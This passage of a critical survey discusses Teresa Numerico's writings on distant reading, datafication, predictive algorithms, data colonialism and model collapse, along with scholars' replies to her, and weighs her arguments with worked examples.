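Another example is Google Ngram, a tool that shows how often a word appears each year in the books Google has scanned. Numerico objects that the collection is incomplete, especially in languages other than English, and full of errors made by the software that turns scanned pages into text. Printers before about 1800 used a long s that looks like an f, so the software often read "best" as "beft", and a graph of "best" could show a sudden rise around 1800 even if people used the word no more than before. She was wrong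 to suggest that Google saw no need to correct such errors, since it released a version with better text recognition in 2012. A scholar who did not know about the long s could still have drawn a false conclusion.

Most of the article is about "distant reading", which the literary historian Franco Moretti made famous at the Stanford Literary Lab. One person can read only a tiny part of the world's literature, so Moretti proposed using computers to find patterns across thousands of works. Numerico thinks this made scholars less careful about texts. An earlier generation of digital humanists had argued over how to encode a single work properly. In distant reading, she says, the size of the collection matters more than whether it is complete or accurate, and a program may sort texts by assumptions that nobody states. She takes Moretti to believe that programming can give critics a clarity that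 ordinary criticism never could.

Moretti is more cautious than Numerico makes him sound. In a 2016 passage that she quotes, he writes that computers gather data quickly but that "only patience will do" for explaining the results. His colleagues Ryan Heuser and Long Le-Khac, who studied 2,958 nineteenth-century British novels, ask "How do we get from numbers to meaning?", which is very close to Numerico's own question.

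Her argument is convincing against Anderson but weaker against distant reading. Every measurement involves choices, but the result can still show that the person measuring was wrong. A critic who expects a word to become rarer over the century may count it and find the opposite. Numerico also calls the gaps and choices in a collection "definitive" for anyone who studies the texts later. This is true only if the first team leaves them undisclosed, as she says many do. If the team publishes its list of books and its code, others can add what is missing and count again.

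Following the media scholars David Berry and Anders Fagerjord, Numerico calls for "critical digital humanities", in which scholars examine their methods as part of the research and do not settle on one standard procedure. She also warns that the humanities face a "slow euthanasia" if their students get mainly technical training. This is quite a change of emphasis from *L'umanista digitale*, which she co-wrote, and it brings her closer to Namora. Numerico (2022) published a Portuguese version of the article in Porto, in *DADOS, MODELOS E INTERPRETAÇÕES*.

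### The online self

*The Aesthetics and Politics of the Online Self* (2021) extends these questions from texts to people. Users of a social network decide what to show of themselves, but the company decides which posts others see first, and many users learn to present themselves in ways that do well. The book grew out of a 2017 conference called "Fear and Loathing of the Online Self". The conference title and the book's subtitle, "A Savage Journey into the Heart of Digital Cultures", both play on Hunter S. Thompson's novel *Fear and Loathing in Las Vegas*.

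Geert Lovink, a Dutch media theorist, founded the Institute of Network Cultures and has criticised social media platforms for many years. Donatella Della Ratta, of John Cabot University, had studied how Syrians filmed and shared their uprising and the war that followed. Peter Sarram teaches media studies at the same university. Numerico contributed her knowledge of how platforms collect and sort data. The four editors wrote the introduction and epilogue together, and Numerico lists no chapter of her own in the volume, so it is hard to say which of its ideas are hers.

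## The critique of big data and machine learning

Numerico's second solo book, *Big Data e algoritmi. Prospettive critiche* ("Big data and algorithms: critical perspectives"), came out with Carocci in 2021. The *Book of Abstracts* from the February 2026 conference of SIpEIA, Italy's society for the ethics of AI, still describes it as her most recent solo book in Italian. The book is about datafication, which turns activities and people into digital records that a program can count and process.

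In the book, Numerico criticises a way of thinking as much as a technology. She had criticised much the same thinking in Chris Anderson's "end of theory", but here it is applied to people's behaviour. Antonelli (2021), in *Una radicale società della digitalizzazione*, calls it an extreme pragmatism with superficiality as its highest value. The review, published in *il manifesto*, for which Numerico also writes, is warm, but at the end Antonelli wonders how long the flaws the book dwells on will keep such systems from working fully as investment grows. Some of Numerico's objections do depend on the systems working badly, but others would hold even if the predictions became very accurate.

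### Correlation, induction and similarity

Numerico (2021) sets out the theory of knowledge behind this critique in *Tecnologia digitale, dati e algoritmi per riorganizzare gli schemi dell'esperienza cognitiva*. She argues that modern scientists looked for what produced appearances, whereas data-driven science only predicts them. She draws on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who points out that a successful prediction does not by itself explain anything.

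She also disputes the belief that more data means fewer errors, citing work by Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo on correlations that arise by chance. Among 1,000 unrelated quantities there are 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one unrelated pair in a thousand will produce about 500 false links. With 10,000 quantities it will produce about 50,000. Analysts can weed out most of these by testing them on fresh data, so the problem is a good reason to avoid careless work but only a weak argument against the whole method.

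Using correlations to make predictions about people then requires two assumptions. The first is induction, the expectation that the past will repeat itself, which Numerico calls a strongly conservative hypothesis about society. The second is that people who share some traits will also be alike in others. A system that makes this second assumption sorts people into groups and gives less weight to their differences. According to Numerico, the basis of all discrimination is attributing a group's features to its members regardless of how each of them behaves.

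She accepts that this hardly matters in some settings, such as a streaming service, where recommending the wrong film has no serious consequences. She is concerned about using the same method to decide who receives welfare benefits or to estimate whether a convicted person will reoffend.

### Who chooses the categories

Numerico states the case most compactly in her article for the 2025 round table that Semi introduced, which grew out of a seminar she gave in June 2024. She limits her critique to systems that make predictions about people and grants that AI can be useful in many other fields. In her January 2025 essay *I tycoon sono allergici alle regole* (Numerico, 2025), she gives the example of reducing water waste, because statistics works better on phenomena that are more stable than social and psychological ones.

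Numerico begins her argument with the printing press, which multiplied books but still left people to read and interpret them. Digital records differ, she says, because the device that stores them can also interpret them, and there are far too many for people to check the result by reading. She calls this unprecedented, which is not quite right, since punched-card machines counted answers in the 1890 American census. But those machines only tallied categories that officials had fixed in advance, while a learning system can find groupings that nobody specified.

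People still make many of the choices in big data and machine learning. Numerico cites *Sorting Things Out* (1999), in which Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. Counting involves similar judgements, even when the number looks exact. Numerico also quotes the political scientist Deborah Stone, who gives the example of the American founders settling a political dispute between North and South by counting each slave as three-fifths of a person.

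In machine learning, designers have to choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want to know. Numerico's example is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed in the 2010s. Nobody can measure in advance who will be a good employee, so the company trained the system on past CVs. Most came from men, and the system learned to prefer men. Amazon eventually abandoned the tool.

Numerico says that the CVs belonged to people Amazon had already hired, but the Reuters report she relies on says that they came from applicants over a ten-year period. The report adds that the system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and that recruiters never relied on its rankings alone. Amazon's engineers corrected for the terms they had found, but they could not be sure that the system would not pick up others. This uncertainty is the strongest part of the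 example for her purposes, because deleting the applicant's sex from the data does not help much if many other details reveal it.

### From the group to the person

Numerico then argues, more contentiously, that statistics describes a series of cases and does not permit a judgement about any single one. Institutions nevertheless use it to refuse a particular person a mortgage or a benefit.

Suppose a bank's system gives each of 1,000 loan applicants a 20 per cent risk of default, and the estimate is exactly right, so 200 of them would default if they got the money. If the bank refuses them all, it turns away 800 people who would have repaid, and it cannot use the score to identify those people.

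The score alone does not determine whether the bank should refuse, either. If each repaid loan earns 1,000 euros and each default costs 5,000, lending to all of them loses 200,000 euros. If each repaid loan earns 2,000 euros instead, lending to the same applicants at the same risk makes 600,000. The decision also depends on the objective function, the quantity that a learning system's designers set it to maximise or minimise. Here that is the bank's profit, but the designers could have chosen another quantity.

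Numerico is right that the prediction and the decision are different things. But she goes too far in concluding that the predictive capacity of these systems has no legitimacy in individual cases, because medicine and insurance apply group frequencies to single cases all the time. A doctor may prescribe a drug to patients with a one-in-five risk of a heart attack, although four in five of them would not have had one without it. An insurer charges young drivers more without claiming to know which of them will crash. A loan officer who goes by experience is also using frequencies, but from fewer cases and without writing them down. If lenders refused to use a predictive score, applicants would still be judged by generalisation, and might be judged by a worse one.

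But the patient benefits from the treatment and can decline it, while the 800 reliable applicants are disadvantaged for the bank's sake. That is a reason to give them an explanation, a chance to offer other evidence and access to someone who can make an exception, which Stone also asks for. Elsewhere in the article, Numerico says only that people should not trust such systems blindly or automate certain decisions without checks, a milder claim that is much easier to defend. Her article does not compare the systems' errors with those of the officials they replace.

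### Unstable worlds and unshared checks

Her fourth premise is that projecting the past onto the future assumes a stable world. She takes this from the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, and thinks the assumption fails for social relations, which change quickly and depend on too many connected factors. Her example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's searches. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was about twice the official level. But some parts of social life are more stable than others. The number of road accidents in a country changes fairly slowly from year to year, and insurers profit from that stability. How far a given prediction can be trusted therefore has to be checked case by case, which is a less sweeping conclusion than Numerico's.

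She makes a better argument in her abstract for SIpEIA, where she says that people, unlike natural phenomena, respond to what others say about them, especially when the source seems powerful. A prediction can therefore act as a prescription. For example, a school's system might mark a pupil as likely to drop out. If the teachers then give up on the pupil and the pupil leaves, the prediction looks accurate. If they offer extra help and the pupil stays, it looks mistaken, even though it did some good. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the system was useful, and a more accurate system would not remove the problem.

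The last premise concerns abduction, or reasoning from an observed fact back to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when a detective finds muddy footprints and infers a burglar. Numerico holds that predictive systems add abduction to induction when they move from correlations to a claim about one person, and that outsiders cannot check this step. Her examples include predictive policing and COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to estimate whether defendants will reoffend.

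The term "abduction" does not fit all of Numerico's cases. Applying a group's default rate to a new applicant produces a forecast but explains nothing. The term fits better when a tax office reads an unusual payment as a sign of fraud. Still, her complaint about checks has some force for forecasts too. In the invented case, a bank that refuses all 1,000 applicants will never see the 800 repayments, so its records will never show what it lost by refusing those people.

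### Data colonialism

Numerico connects these questions about knowledge with the question of who profits. She draws on data colonialism, the thesis of Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias that taking data from social life continues colonial appropriation. On this view, companies first seized land and now cover everyday activity with a digital layer that they alone control. Paccagnella, in *The Erosion of Public Space in the Platform Society*, likewise considers the phenomenon far more pervasive than large companies appropriating personal data.

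The comparison has an obvious weakness, because people still have the data that a company copies from them, while colonial powers took people's land and often their lives. Numerico acknowledges that territorial colonialism was openly violent, and thinks the peoples who suffered it offer the best guide to resisting its digital form. The thesis is more useful as an account of who sets the terms, since a platform's users rarely negotiate what it records and have little say in what the company does with the data.

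### Three responses

Three scholars replied to Numerico in Semi's round table. Tiziano Bonini, a sociologist at Siena, was the most critical. He agreed with most of what she said but thought researchers on technology had been saying it for years. He wanted a longer history, since states were already turning people into data with birth certificates and social security numbers. He also wanted a proper account of how digital capitalism makes money. He found her appeal for critical education vague and a little paternalistic. In his research with Emiliano Treré, many delivery riders and other platform workers could not define an algorithm but had learned to trick one. Bonini thinks social scientists should learn from them.

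Numerico accepted a good deal of this. She replied that resistance can be effective without theory, but that theory can support it, and that she can contribute by refuting the claim that these systems are infallible. She agreed that platforms continue industrial capitalism, and described what she thinks is new about them. A booking platform, for example, owns no hotel rooms but takes a kind of rent from every transaction between guest and hotel, sets the rules for both, and leaves them with the business risks. This partly supplies the economics that Bonini found missing. But the original critique is still familiar, and infallibility is an easy target because few people who build or buy such systems claim they are infallible.

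Laura Sartori, a sociologist at Bologna, was more sympathetic but wanted more about power and the global division of labour. She thought Numerico had only touched on the poorly paid workers in Africa and Latin America who label AI training data. One of her examples also strengthens Numerico's point about categories. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam looked for welfare fraud with a scoring system whose criteria included gender, migration background and command of Dutch. Sartori blames the choice of criteria and the lack of checks more than the data. Numerico answered that theories of knowledge and relations of domination belong together, and that critics should examine objective functions as well as training data. Numerico had mentioned data workers in her article, but her answer to Sartori adds little about their pay or conditions.

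Paola Rudan, a political theorist also at Bologna, disagreed most deeply. Numerico calls the categories in these systems arbitrary, which suggests that a better-informed designer could choose others. Rudan replies that the categories express social domination. Platforms that match domestic workers with households, for instance, profit from the idea that women are naturally suited to care, and from the low value that racism puts on the work of black and migrant women. The designers did not invent these ideas, and retraining the software would leave them in place. Rudan also doubts that democratic control can solve the problem, since algorithms already shape how citizens communicate and how the state acts. She hopes instead for collective action by people whom the systems sort into separate groups.

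Numerico called this perspective fertile and adopted its conclusion about collective action. She argued that the systems are more fragile than they look, partly because they may run out of data, but she did not explain how democratic control could work under the conditions Rudan describes.

### Will the data run out?

Here Numerico makes two empirical claims, and neither has held up well. First, she claims that developers may run out of training data. She cites a forecast by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, who expected language models to use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. That may still happen, but it would not stop progress by itself. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and the models improved greatly in 2025 and 2026.

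The second claim is that developers cannot train new models entirely on synthetic data, or data generated by other models, because the results would inevitably deteriorate. Numerico relies on experiments that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each new model on the previous one's output, and the later models lost the rarer features of the original data.

The set-up matters greatly, as another invented example shows. A program estimates the average height in a town from 100 people. It then makes up 100 heights scattered around its estimate, calculates a new average from those alone, and repeats the process. Every round adds a new error of the same typical size, so the expected squared error after ten rounds is ten times what it was after the first. If the program instead keeps all the earlier heights, including the real ones, and averages everything,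 each new batch counts for less than the one before. The expected squared error after ten rounds is only 1.55 times the first, and it never exceeds 1.65 times, however long the program runs.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments with language models in 2024. In 2025 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the most alarming forecasts depend on conditions that developers can easily avoid, such as throwing away the real data. Developers who carelessly train models on a closed loop of machine output risk deterioration, but it is not inevitable.

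Numerico's January 2025 essay contains a partial counterexample. Numerico considers it more than likely that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and reports that the result rivalled ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. This was a single step from one model to another, so it does not refute Shumailov's experiment, but it does show that machine-generated data can produce a very good model. The same essay lists driverless cars among the industry's failures on the grounds that they could not get beyond testing, although they were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. Both cases show why Antonelli's question about how long the flaws would last was a good one.

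### What she proposes

Numerico treats regulation, education and practical action as parts of a single strategy. In *Le piattaforme digitali*, Numerico (2023) starts from the problem that a state's authority stops at its border, while a platform's headquarters may be far from the people it affects. She wants institutions that can protect workers, citizens and users despite this distance. In her January 2025 essay, she supports the European Union's first attempts at regulation, including the AI Act, and calls for limits on drawing statistical hypotheses from personal data. She also warns public bodies against depending so heavily on one supplier that they can no longer switch.

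The essay's most concrete case is an Italian court's ruling against "Frank", the algorithm Deliveroo used to rank its delivery riders. Frank lowered the ranking of riders who missed a booked shift, whether they had been ill, on strike or careless. The company could run its software from anywhere, but Italian labour law applied because the riders worked in Italy. The case suggests Rudan may be too pessimistic about public control, at least where workers have a union to bring the claim.

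For Numerico, critical education means teaching people to demand an explanation they can understand when an automated system gives them an answer. She also wants the humanities and social sciences to help evaluate scientific results, because these disciplines are used to considering several interpretations of the same thing. Bonini's charge of vagueness is justified here, because Numerico does not say what such an education would contain or who would provide it.

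She supports her call to action with a passage from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The passage states that "AI does not happen to us" and that people's choices will determine its future, and she uses it to argue against fatalism. Her article does not discuss other dangers the report covers, such as misuse or loss of control. Il Foglio's *Waiting for the AI Tartars* (2026) discusses the report's 2026 edition.

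One part of the programme is hard to reconcile with the rest. In her contribution to Semi's round table, Numerico writes that democracy rests on access to correct knowledge, and a few paragraphs later that people must give up the universality of knowledge and truth to protect social justice. She probably means that no single point of view, and certainly no company's database, should pass for the whole truth. But a woman rejected by a recruiting tool needs to be able to show that the tool treats women worse than men, and that this is true for the company as well as for her.
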